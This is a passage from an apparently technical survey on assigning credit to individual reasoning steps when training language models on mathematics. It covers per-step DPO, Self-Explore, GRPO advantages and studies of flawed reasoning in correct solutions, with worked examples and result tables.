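Zhang and colleagues got better results by combining sampling with a judge. They kept only solutions for which both methods placed the first error at the same step, about 40 percent of the data. A model trained on this smaller set found errors about as well as one trained on all the judged labels. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatically generated step labels can be worse than judged or human ones and that this kind of filtering helps.

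A low score for a true step can be reasonable if the developer only wants more right answers, because a model that usually fails after that step may do better by taking another route. A high score for a false step is more dangerous. Scoring the false conversion in Kimber's recipe by its continuations would probably give it a positive advantage, because it leads to the right total there, but a judge who knows the units would reject it.

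## Learning from wrong solutions at the step where they fail

Step values can show where a wrong solution failed, but RFT can't use that information because it only imitates correct solutions. A method that learns from wrong solutions has to lower the probability of the failing step without ruining the model. Setlur and colleagues chose direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a simple way to train models on human preferences. DPO trains on pairs of texts and raises the probability of the preferred text in each pair relative to the rejected one.

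### The DPO loss

Let *y*<sup>+</sup> be the preferred solution to problem *x* and *y*<sup>−</sup> the rejected one. The reference model π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage of training. The standard loss, which training minimizes, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

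The logistic function σ(*m*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−m</sup>) turns the margin *m* into a probability. The margin measures how much more training has favored *y*<sup>+</sup> than *y*<sup>−</sup>. The constant β controls how far the model moves from the reference, and smaller values allow larger changes. Setlur and colleagues print the loss without the negative logarithm. Minimizing their version would teach the model to prefer wrong solutions, so the omission is presumably a misprint.

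For one pair, a training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\, \sigma(-m) \left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right]$$

The first term in the brackets raises the probability of the correct solution, as in RFT, and the second lowers the probability of the wrong one. The factor σ(−*m*) is 0.5 at the start and about 0.05 once the margin reaches 3, so a pair has less influence as the model learns to separate its two solutions.

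The loss depends only on the difference between the two solutions' log-probabilities, so it can improve while both solutions become less likely. If the log-probability of the correct solution falls by 2 and that of the wrong one by 9, the difference grows, although the correct solution is now about seven times less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, on a single prompt to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. Their analysis predicts a larger drop when the model represents the two responses similarly. This matters for mathematics because a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem may differ in only one line.

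### What goes wrong with whole solutions

The simplest way to apply DPO to reasoning is to pair any correct solution with any wrong one. In this invented pair for Ken's problem, the correct solution contains the false claim about the brownies, and the wrong solution is sound until it multiplies where it should add.

| Step | Correct solution (DPO raises it) | Wrong solution (DPO lowers it) |
|---|---|---|
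| 1 | The beans weigh 2 pounds. | The beans weigh 2 pounds. |
| 2 | The brownies weigh 3 × 2 = 6 pounds, so the box weighs 6. | Tripling gives 2 × 3 = 6. |
| 3 | More beans give 6 + 2 = 8. | More beans give 6 × 2 = 12. |
| 4 | Doubling gives 8 × 2 = 16. | Doubling gives 12 × 2 = 24. |

The first step is the same in both solutions, so training's two opposing effects on its probability cancel. At the second step, the solutions branch from identical text, and training moves probability from the sound step to the false one. The third step is the only one where training shifts probability in the right direction. The doubling at the end of the wrong solution is correct arithmetic on a wrong weight, but training still makes it less likely.

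One pair can mislead in this way, but some of the errors average out over many pairs. Suppose that after the first step the model makes the false claim 20 percent of the time, and that it succeeds in 20 percent of those cases and 70 percent of the others. Of 100 solutions, 4 of the 60 correct ones and 16 of the 40 wrong ones contain the claim. That is about 7 percent of the preferred solutions and 40 percent of the rejected ones, so training on random pairs lowers the claim's probability on average. Whole-solution DPO assigns some credit to steps, but it needs many pairs per problem to do so reliably. Averaging doesn't stop it from penalizing the steps that follow an error, because a line such as "Doubling gives 12 × 2 = 24" occurs almost only in wrong solutions.

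### Self-Explore

In *Self-Explore*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) developed the step-level pairs that Setlur and colleagues built on. They first train a model by RFT. The model then samples four continuations after each step of a wrong solution, and the first step from which all four fail is the "first pit". To build a pair, they move everything before the pit into the prompt, then use the pit alone as the rejected text and a complete correct continuation from the same point as the preferred text.

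In the wrong solution to Ken's problem, the pit should be "More beans give 6 × 2 = 12". The prompt contains the problem and the two sound steps, and the preferred text might be "More beans give 6 + 2 = 8. Doubling gives 8 × 2 = 16." Training does not target the two sound steps or use the doubling that follows the pit in the wrong solution. If no step qualifies as a pit, the program discards the solution.

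The researchers tested the method on Mistral-7B, Llemma-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. Accuracy was 10 to 13 percentage points higher than with supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K, and 2 to 3.5 points higher on MATH. Part of this gain comes from the RFT stage, so to isolate the effect of the pairs, the table gives DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy, in percent, after DPO on different kinds of pair.

| Rejected text | Preferred text | GSM8K | MATH |
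|---|---|---|---|
| Whole wrong solution | Whole correct solution | 74.83 | 34.92 |
| Pit only | Complete correct continuation | 78.47 | 37.68 |
| Pit only | First step of the continuation | 75.74 | 35.76 |
| Pit and everything after it | Complete correct continuation | 75.89 | 36.82 |

On MATH, the model scored 34.82 percent before any DPO, so training on whole-solution pairs added almost nothing. Penalizing the steps after the pit lowered the GSM8K score by 2.6 points, which supports the idea that these steps aren't the source of the error. But reducing the preferred text to a single step removed about three quarters of the gain on GSM8K and more than two thirds on MATH. Much of the benefit therefore depends on training on complete correct continuations, and some of it may simply come from having more good examples.

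Using more continuations to find the pit did not help. Mistral-7B scored 71.0 percent on GSM8K with four continuations per step and 70.1 percent with 32. More continuations reduce sampling error, but they also make the criterion stricter. From a step with a value of 0.05, all four continuations fail 81 percent of the time, but all 32 fail only 19 percent of the time. With 32, the program misses many nearly hopeless steps and cuts too late.

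In Self-Explore, Hwang and colleagues look for bad steps only in wrong solutions. They argue that when the answer can be any number, a right answer strongly indicates error-free reasoning. This contradicts the findings of Mang and colleagues, whose annotators found flaws in correct solutions, especially on olympiad problems. Self-Explore can still weaken a spurious habit if the habit also causes wrong answers in other solutions.

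### Per-step DPO

Setlur and colleagues call their version per-step DPO. Their algorithm has two parts, and most of their experiments use only the first:

1. Take a problem and a correct solution to it, written by the stronger model or by the model in training.
2. Sample wrong solutions from the fine-tuned model. The researchers used eight per problem.
3. Estimate the value after each step of each wrong solution.
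4. Find the first step with the lowest value and cut the solution off after it.
5. Store a pair in which the correct solution is preferred and the fragment rejected.
6. When all the pairs are ready, train with the DPO loss, using the fine-tuned model as the reference.

The third line estimates each step's value with a single best-of-5 trial, so each step scores either 1 or 0. The fourth line depends on these coarse scores, which place the cut at the first step from which all five continuations fail. With exact values, the lowest would normally be the 0 at the end of a wrong solution, and the cut would remove nothing. The values below are invented.

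| Last step of the wrong solution | True value | Chance that all five continuations fail |
|---|---|---|
| The beans weigh 2 pounds. | 0.60 | 1% |
| Tripling gives 2 × 3 = 6. | 0.80 | under 0.1% |
| More beans give 6 × 2 = 12. | 0.05 | 77% |
| Doubling gives 12 × 2 = 24. | 0 | 100% |

The program would cut this solution in the right place about three times out of four. Otherwise it would usually reject the whole solution, as standard DPO does. The rule works less well on hard problems. If the model solves a problem only 5 percent of the time, five continuations from even a perfect first step will probably all fail.

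The algorithm also differs from Self-Explore in how it forms the pair. As printed, it pairs the fragment, including the sound steps at its start, with a correct solution that may begin quite differently. In Ken's problem, that would lower the probability of "Tripling gives 2 × 3 = 6" along with that of the mistake, and could raise the probability of the false claim about the brownies. However, Setlur and colleagues write that they generated their data by Hwang and colleagues' procedure, which puts the sound steps into the prompt. The two descriptions imply different training data, and the second would assign credit much better.

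Part 2 applies the same search to correct solutions sampled from the fine-tuned model. The program looks for the first step whose value is low relative to the others, cuts the solution after that step, and adds the fragment as another rejected text. Only this part directly targets spurious steps in correct solutions. In the flawed solution to Ken's problem, the fragment would ideally end with "The brownies weigh 3 × 2 = 6 pounds", before the model recovers. But the value at that point is 0.20, so five continuations would all fail only about a third of the time, and one trial would often miss the step.

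### The link with reinforcement learning

Setlur and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, DPO on step-level pairs leads to the same policy as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. This older method imitates the model's own steps but weights each one by the exponential of its advantage *A*:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{sft}}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{1:i-1})\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A(x, y_{1:i})}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

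Here π<sub>sft</sub> is the fine-tuned model, which is also the reference model in the DPO loss, and *L* is the number of steps. In the proof, the two texts in each pair share an opening and differ only in the next step, and the fine-tuned model samples both versions of that step. The label is random and favors step *a* over step *b* with probability σ(*A*<sub>a</sub> − *A*<sub>b</sub>).

The proof derives the best policy for each objective and finds that the two agree. For a fixed opening, the advantage-weighted objective is a sum over the possible next steps *s*, in which log π(*s*) has the weight π<sub>sft</sub>(*s*) e<sup>A(s)/β</sup>. The probabilities must add up to one, and under that condition the sum is largest when they are proportional to the weights:

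$$\pi^*(s) \propto \pi_{\text{sft}}(s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

DPO treats σ(*m*) as a prediction of which step the label will favor. Its loss is lowest when the prediction matches the true probability, so the margin must equal the difference in advantage:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(a)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(b)} = A_a - A_b$$

This can hold for every pair only if β log(π(*s*) / π<sub>sft</sub>(*s*)) equals *A*(*s*) plus a constant, which gives the same formula for π*.

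In Ken's problem, the false claim about the brownies has a probability of 20 percent and an advantage of −0.40, while the other steps at that point have an average advantage of +0.10. With those other steps treated as one, the formula reduces the false claim's probability to 4.5 percent with β = 0.3, the researchers' setting for GSM8K, and to 0.2 percent with β = 0.1, their setting for MATH. Idealized RFT, which fits all the model's correct solutions perfectly, would reduce it to 6.7 percent. RFT therefore also discourages harmful steps, but it only scales each step's probability in proportion to its value. Neither method discourages a false step that usually leads to the right answer on the training problems.

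A second theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement over the fine-tuned model. The bound is larger when some of the available steps have high advantages, and smaller when the estimates are too high or there are few training problems. With exact values and β = 0.1, its main term guarantees a gain of 7.8 points in Ken's problem. The actual gain would be 9.9 points, from 60 to 69.9 percent.

The practical method doesn't meet the conditions of the equivalence theorem. It uses values instead of advantages, estimates them only on a few wrong solutions, and prefers a whole solution to a fragment instead of one step to another. Under the theorem, a step with an advantage of +0.10 would be preferred to one with −0.40 only 62 percent of the time, but in practice the correct solution is always preferred. The loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, and the result depends on when training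 stops. The theorem explains why step-level pairs make sense, but it can't predict how well the method works on real data.

### Results on mathematics problems

Setlur and colleagues tested per-step DPO on DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B, using 8,000 to 128,000 synthetic problems. Per-step DPO made fewer errors than supervised fine-tuning at every dataset size and kept improving as they added problems. On DeepSeek-Math-7B, it also clearly beat RFT. The researchers estimate that supervised fine-tuning would need eight times as many problems to match the accuracy of per-step DPO, and twice as many to match that of RFT.

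This eightfold gain in data corresponds to about 27 percent fewer errors on GSM8K and 10 percent fewer on MATH, by the paper's own estimates of how errors fall with more data. An error rate of 30 percent on GSM8K would fall to about 22 percent, and one of 60 percent on MATH to about 54 percent.

On MATH, standard DPO did not improve on supervised fine-tuning, even after the researchers adjusted β. Pairing solutions whose texts differed most helped somewhat, but less than per-step DPO did. The researchers also measured the average value after each of the first eight steps of the models' solutions. Per-step DPO raised it at every step, whereas standard DPO left it low at the early steps, where a mistake can do the most damage.

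The researchers had thought per-step DPO might not raise the share of problems solved at least once in five attempts, since it trains the model towards its own best-of-5 performance. But that share also rose, so by this measure the method did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already solve within five attempts.

Per-step DPO also recovered some of the accuracy lost in the insertion experiment, raising it by more than 6 percentage points. This shows that the method can reduce a flaw deliberately trained into a model. The test favored per-step DPO, however, because the researchers had chosen inserted steps that led to wrong answers in sampled continuations, and the method uses the same property to identify bad steps.

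Adding Part 2 further lowered the error rate on MATH at every dataset size. The new pairs come from correct solutions, so this result is directly relevant to spurious steps. But Part 2 also adds training pairs, so some of the improvement could come from having more data.

Setlur and colleagues also tried a filtered version of RFT that imitates only steps with high advantages, taken from both correct and wrong solutions. They report that it resolved the poor scaling they had seen when adding correct solutions to a fixed set of problems. This is some of the best evidence that spurious steps contributed to the poor scaling. It also suggests that knowing which steps help matters more than using DPO. However, the filtered data included good steps from wrong solutions, so the experiment changed more than the number of spurious steps.

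### What the method costs

The eightfold figure compares numbers of problems, not amounts of computation. For eight wrong solutions of four steps each, the program needs values at three points per solution and five continuations per point, or 120 continuations per problem. With eight steps per solution, it needs 280. RFT samples 100 full solutions per problem. Finding eight wrong solutions can require more computation, because a model that fails 10 percent of the time must produce about 80 solutions to get them.

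Setlur and colleagues estimate that replicating all their experiments would take about 1,000 hours on machines with eight H100 graphics processors. They spent about $3,000 on credits for generating the synthetic data. If the 1,000 hours refer to whole machines, the total is 8,000 processor-hours, which would cost more than the credits even at a dollar an hour. In that case, the method saved on data, which was cheaper than computing. It makes more economic sense where good problems are scarce or people have to write them.

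### The star-graph experiment

To find out when per-step DPO works, Setlur and colleagues used a path-finding task from Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024). Each problem lists the connections of a small graph in random order, followed by a start node and a goal node. In one training example, the start is node 8, the goal is node 13, and the connections are 8 to 3, 3 to 10, 14 to 13, 10 to 1, 17 to 14 and 8 to 17.

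Two paths lead from the start. One goes through 3 and 10 to 1, and the other goes through 17 and 14 to the goal, 13. Only the first move is hard, because the model has to trace the path backwards from 13 to choose between 3 and 17. After choosing 17, it only has to look up the connections from 17 to 14 and from 14 to 13.

During supervised fine-tuning, a model can reduce its loss without learning to trace backwards. It learns to look up the later nodes, then memorizes the right first move for each training graph. On a new graph it can only guess between two paths, so it is right half the time. This memorization resembles a spurious habit, since it gives right answers on the training problems but fails on others.

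The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 30,000 such graphs and tested it on 1,000 new ones. They started per-step DPO from three saved versions of the model. In each training iteration, they sampled five continuations per point from the current model. They then paired the step with the highest advantage against the one with the lowest, where both followed the same opening. These pairs come much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions than the mathematics pairs do.

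| Starting point | State of the fine-tuned model | Result of per-step DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration 60 | Under-trained, with high errors on training and new graphs | Test error falls sharply |
| Iteration 200 | Stopped when the loss on separate validation graphs was lowest | Test error falls sharply |
| Iteration 580 | Over-trained, with low loss on training graphs and high loss on others | No improvement over supervised fine-tuning |

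A model that guesses the first move provides a clear signal, because the value is 0.5 before the move, close to 1 after the right node and 0 after the wrong one. Five samples include both nodes 94 percent of the time, so the program can nearly always form a useful pair. If the model has memorized the graph and picks the right node 99 percent of the time, five samples include the wrong one only 5 percent of the time. The program can then rarely form such a pair, although the model would still be guessing on a new graph.

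The result may also depend on how much of the data the model had already seen at each starting point. Each iteration used 128 graphs, so the model at iteration 200 had trained on at most 25,600 examples, less than one pass through the data. By iteration 580, it had trained for about two and a half passes. If the program went through the graphs in order, the successful runs estimated values partly on graphs the model had not seen, while the failed run used only familiar ones. Fresh graphs might therefore have exposed the over-trained model's guessing again and allowed it to improve, but the researchers don't report testing this.

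In their mathematics experiments, Setlur and colleagues sampled their RFT data from a model trained for only two passes through the training set, to avoid an over-trained starting point. When they measured the accuracy of supervised fine-tuning, they trained for five passes.

### Rejecting steps without retraining the model

In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) also compare steps that follow the same opening, but for a different purpose. They leave the reasoning model unchanged and train a small add-on, called a gate, to judge each step as the model produces it. If the gate rejects a step, the model generates a new one from the same point. A step here is a block of up to 2,048 tokens, far longer than a line of a GSM8K solution.

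The researchers first checked whether sampled continuations could measure the effect of one such step. With 16 continuations at each point, they could reliably detect only 2 to 24 percent of the changes in value between neighboring points, depending on the model. In one solution, the average change was about 0.05, and detecting a change of that size would take roughly 1,600 continuations per point. No single change in that solution was large enough to detect, but together the changes lowered the value from 0.89 to 0.19.

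They therefore compare the value at each point with the value at the start of the solution. The first step at which the value is clearly below 70 percent of its starting level gets the label "reject", and earlier steps that are clearly above that threshold get "accept". Steps too close to the threshold to classify get no label, and neither do steps after the rejected one, because the rejected step may have caused their low values. Measuring relative to the start also avoids a weakness of the all-continuations-fail rule, which marks the first step as wrong whenever the problem is hard.

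One part of the gate's training uses pairs of steps sampled after the same opening, one acceptable and one not. If *z*<sup>+</sup> and *z*<sup>−</sup> are the gate's scores for them, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(z^+ - z^-)}\right) = -\log \sigma(z^+ - z^-)$$

This is the DPO loss with the gate's scores in place of the log-ratios. Both steps continue the same text, so the gate can't separate them by how hard the problem is or how late in the solution they come. A final stage of reinforcement learning then trains the gate on whether the completed solutions reach the right answer.

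The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five sets of competition problems, with the number of generated tokens relative to a single attempt in brackets.

| Model | Single attempt | With the gate | Majority vote of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5 | 64.6 (1.21) | 62.4 (8.11) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1 | 30.5 (1.40) | 30.2 (8.06) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7 | 66.8 (1.28) | 70.6 (7.34) |

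For Qwen3-14B, rejecting steps at random brought no gain, so the improvement doesn't come from resampling alone. Training the gate without the same-opening pairs reduced its accuracy from 64.6 to 58.5 percent. Labeling every low-value step as bad, instead of only the first, reduced it to 57.1 percent. Hwang and colleagues saw a similar loss when they penalized everything after the pit. Three of the five problem sets contain only 30 to 33 problems, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain.

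The gate saves computation when the model answers questions, but training it took about 200 hours per model on a machine with H200 processors. Like step values, its labels measure whether a step is useful, not whether it is true. Xiong and colleagues found that only 6 to 12 percent of candidate steps were clearly worse than the best alternative from the same point. In long solutions, finding these few bad steps may be harder than deciding what to do with them. Per-step DPO has the same difficulty, and its published tests used much shorter solutions.

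## Online reinforcement learning with one reward per solution

Per-step DPO has to sample continuations to find the step where a solution fails. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually skips this search and gives each whole solution a single reward. Do its penalties for wrong answers still remove spurious steps?

### How GRPO assigns credit

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of *G* solutions to the same problem and scores each one against the others. If solution *i* has reward *R*<sub>i</sub>, its advantage is

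$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

This advantage is computed for the whole solution, and the policy gradient weights every token in the solution by it. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move a token's probability, but every token is still assigned the same advantage.

If three of eight solutions to Ken's problem are correct, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct solution then has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one has −0.77. A false statement in a correct solution, such as that the brownies weigh 6 pounds, gets +1.29, while a correct step before the error in a wrong solution, such as tripling 2 pounds, gets −0.77.

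The weights depend only on the share *p* of correct solutions in the group. They are √((1 − *p*)/*p*) for a correct solution and −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a wrong one.

| Correct solutions out of eight | Weight of each correct one | Weight of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

A single right answer on a hard problem therefore gets twice the weight of each right answer in the group with three. This weighting is bad for reasoning quality because correct solutions to hard problems are the most likely to contain flaws. When all eight solutions are correct, they provide no training signal for GRPO, even if some of their reasoning is bad.

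### When many groups average out a bad step

The rewards in a single group can be misleading, but training uses many groups. In the earlier example, the model solves Ken's problem 60 percent of the time and makes the false claim about the brownies in 20 percent of its solutions. Solutions with the claim are correct only 20 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for those without it. With large groups, a solution containing the claim gets +0.82 if it is correct and −1.22 if it is wrong, for an average of −0.82. Solutions without the claim average +0.20. These averages are the step advantages of −0.40 and +0.10 divided by the standard deviation of 0.49. With enough samples, one reward per solution therefore penalizes the claim on average, just as sampling continuations would.

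Later steps also get credit for the steps before them. This does no harm on average, because every alternative at that point gets the same credit for those earlier steps.

A small effect takes many samples to detect. If a step lowers the chance of success only from 60 to 55 percent, it takes about 400 solutions containing that step for the difference to reach two standard errors. If a fifth of solutions contain the step, collecting those 400 takes 250 groups of eight. Averaging over a single problem is too slow, so this works only if the same kind of flawed step appears in many problems.

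Some flaws would survive any amount of sampling. Betty's unused total may get an average credit of zero, and Kimber's false conversion gets positive credit on her recipe. A flaw can also survive because the model has become too accurate. At 99 percent accuracy, 85 percent of groups of sixteen solutions contain no wrong solution, so they don't change the model.

### An early comparison of answer and step supervision

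Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter model. One version started from a prompt with five worked examples and learned only from final answers. Another imitated solutions written by people, which the researchers count as step supervision because people supplied every step. Annotators then checked 200 solutions with correct final answers from each trained model for major mistakes. Each model in the table answered a test problem by generating 96 solutions and taking the most common answer.

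| Training | Wrong final answers | Flawed among correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then final answers | 20.2% | 12.1% |

The first two versions were almost equally accurate, but the one trained on answers alone had far more flawed solutions. The flaw rates are imprecise because the two annotators often disagreed. For the answer-only version, both annotators found flaws in 7.9 percent of solutions, and at least one did in 31.7 percent. The rise from 11.4 to 12.1 percent is not statistically significant.

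One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. In one solution, the answer-only model correctly finds 6 masks a day, then states that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by 2 to get 12. Because 12 is correct, a reward based only on the final answer doesn't penalize the nonsensical statement.

Uesato and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning, but it uses the same loop as STaR and imitates only correct solutions. Their comparison therefore shows what happens when wrong solutions aren't penalized. They used wrong solutions, along with correct ones, to train a reward model to predict at each step whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched human judgments of the steps 85 percent of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77 percent of the time. The researchers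 suspect that a model can recognize a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer.

Training on this reward model's scores instead of the answer check reduced the flawed share from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. In both cases, the reward model also chose among the 96 solutions. It had learned something about individual steps from wrong solutions, without any step labels. The researchers warn that this may not carry over to other subjects, because bad reasoning in mathematics seldom leads to the right answer.

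### Flaws that persist under penalties

*FAPO*, which found flaws in 20 to 40 percent of correct solutions before training, also tracked flawed correct solutions during an RLVR run. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version of GRPO. The model's accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct solutions that contained flaws stayed around 30 percent throughout.

The decline in flawed positives mentioned earlier comes from a simulation in the same paper. The researchers sorted problems by how often a model solved them, then treated the rarely solved ones as an early stage of learning and the often solved ones as a late stage. Flawed positives were most common in the early group. But the simulation compares hard and easy problems at a single moment, so it mainly repeats the finding that harder problems produce more flawed positives. The actual training run is better evidence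 about training, and it shows no decline.

The 30 percent figure depends on Qwen3-32B as the judge and may be too high. The paper's definition would include a mistake that the model notices and corrects. The judge may also mark sound solutions as flawed. In the counts from Mang and colleagues, Gemini did this to about 17 percent of the solutions that people accepted. If the judge had Gemini's error rates throughout training, a true fall from 20 to 10 percent would appear as a fall from 33 to 25 percent. Such errors could make a decline look smaller but would probably not hide a large one.

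The flaws also seem to have reduced accuracy. When the researchers used the judge to treat flawed positives as wrong solutions, the model improved more slowly at first but ended with better results on the 2024 AIME problems. They infer that flawed solutions help a weak model reach right answers early in training but limit its improvement later.

### Reasoning that the answer doesn't need

Rewarding the final answer can improve a model's reasoning only if the answer depends on that reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They trained Qwen2.5 models on 40 kinds of puzzles and algorithmic tasks, and their main results are for the 3-billion-parameter version.

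The first measure, causal importance, cuts the reasoning off after each token and makes the model answer immediately. If the probability of its final answer is the same at every cut, the answer was fixed before the model wrote any reasoning, and the score is zero. The second measure, sufficiency, gives another model, GPT-4o-mini, the reasoning with the answer deleted, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times.

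Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On a task about rearranging matrices, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan without intermediate results. On tasks where both scores ended low, training the model to answer directly, without reasoning, gave similar or better accuracy.

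These results concern unused and incomplete reasoning, not false steps, but they are relevant to spurious steps because they show how often the reward doesn't depend on the text before the answer. If the model would give the same answer after any reasoning, every step has an advantage of zero, and training doesn't preserve good steps or remove bad ones. This probably happens less often in multi-step mathematics, where a small model needs its written work to reach the answer. Yu and colleagues also found that the scores after training were correlated with those before it, and that a little supervised training on good reasoning before RLVR raised both.

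### The case that answer rewards favor sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that GRPO improves reasoning even though it checks only answers. Let *c* be the share of a model's solutions with sound reasoning, by which they mean accurate and complete. Sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with probability β. If α is greater than β and the groups are large, the average advantages are

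$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{unsound}] = -\frac{c\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is positive and the second negative, so they conclude that training makes sound reasoning more frequent.

The assumption is reasonable for most mathematics problems, but the conclusion holds only on average. Suppose 30 percent of solutions are sound, and that 90 percent of sound solutions (α = 0.9) and 20 percent of unsound ones (β = 0.2) reach the correct answer. Overall accuracy is 41 percent, and the average advantage is +1.00 for sound solutions and −0.43 for unsound ones. The unsound solutions that reach the correct answer still get +1.20 each. The unsound average is negative because the other 80 percent of unsound solutions are wrong.

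A particular shortcut can therefore spread even when the theorem holds. If a shortcut reaches the right answer 60 percent of the time on the training problems, it beats the overall accuracy of 41 percent and gets +0.39 on average. Training will favor it until the model as a whole does better than the shortcut. Wen and colleagues acknowledge a related exception, in which RLVR reinforces a mistaken bias from earlier training that happens to give right answers.

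Wen and colleagues ran their experiments in response to a finding by Yue and colleagues (2025). After RLVR, models solve more problems on the first attempt, but the original model catches up if both get many attempts and one right answer is enough. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the original model's right answers on later attempts came from bad reasoning. They therefore used a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both a right answer and sound reasoning.

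By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RLVR stayed ahead of the original model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, even with 1,024 attempts. The advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, whose problems the original model could already solve within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

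The result depends heavily on the judge, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers ran it several times on each solution, reported results for lenient and strict ways of combining the verdicts, and checked some of the hardest cases themselves. These precautions reduce random errors but not a consistent bias. If the judge favors complete reasoning, it may reject the original model's terse solutions even when they are sound, which would exaggerate the effect of training. Ruling this out would require people to judge solutions from both models without knowing which model produced them.

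### Do the findings conflict?

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked the share of correct solutions with sound reasoning. It rose from the first steps onward, which seems to contradict the constant 30 percent of flawed positives in *FAPO*, but the increase was slow. After 180 training steps, the model solved most of the easier training problems on nearly every attempt, yet a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flaws. GRPO learns little from problems the model almost always solves, so these flaws may last.

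Reasoning can also improve overall while the share of correct solutions with flawed reasoning stays constant. If accuracy rises from 40 to 70 percent and 30 percent of correct solutions remain flawed, the share of all solutions that are correct and free of flawed reasoning rises from 28 to 49 percent.

| Of 100 solutions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and correct | 28 | 49 |
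| Flawed but correct | 12 | 21 |
| Wrong | 60 | 30 |

Sound solutions have become much more frequent, as the theorem predicts, but so have flawed positives. If we count all wrong solutions as unsound, unsound reasoning now reaches the right answer in 21 of 51 cases (41 percent), up from 12 of 72 (17 percent). Wen and colleagues expect this rate to fall during training. If it had stayed at 17 percent, the flawed share of correct solutions would have halved, to about 15 percent. The share stayed constant instead, which suggests that the model has become better at reaching right answers by bad reasoning.

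A less worrying explanation is that the flawed share may be falling on every individual problem while the overall figure stays the same, because an improving model starts to solve harder problems and its first correct solutions to them are often flawed. Wen and colleagues reduce this effect by calculating the share for each problem and then averaging over problems, whereas *FAPO* apparently gives one overall ratio. The studies also used different models and judges. In both, many flaws remain after training on final answers, but the results differ on whether the flawed share falls slowly or not at all.

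Other work suggests that RLVR mostly selects among steps the model already produces. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with their versions before reinforcement learning. Problems that the earlier version got wrong in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points to the gains on any physics or mathematics set. In a small random sample of apparently new steps, nine of the ten that a person confirmed also appeared in the earlier version's samples. Such training can make good steps more frequent, but the steps it selects from include flawed ones.

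*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) offers some evidence on whether RLVR helps a model notice errors. Bangera and Gupta planted arithmetic mistakes in solutions by a 1-billion-parameter model and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers worked about equally well at all 13 saved stages of training. But accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 58.0 to 61.3 percent over those stages, so there was little improvement for better error detection to explain.

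### Learning only from wrong solutions

Training a model only by penalizing its wrong solutions can work surprisingly well. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models on MATH, sampling new solutions throughout training. One version learned only from correct solutions and another only from wrong ones. They compared these with GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm that uses both kinds.

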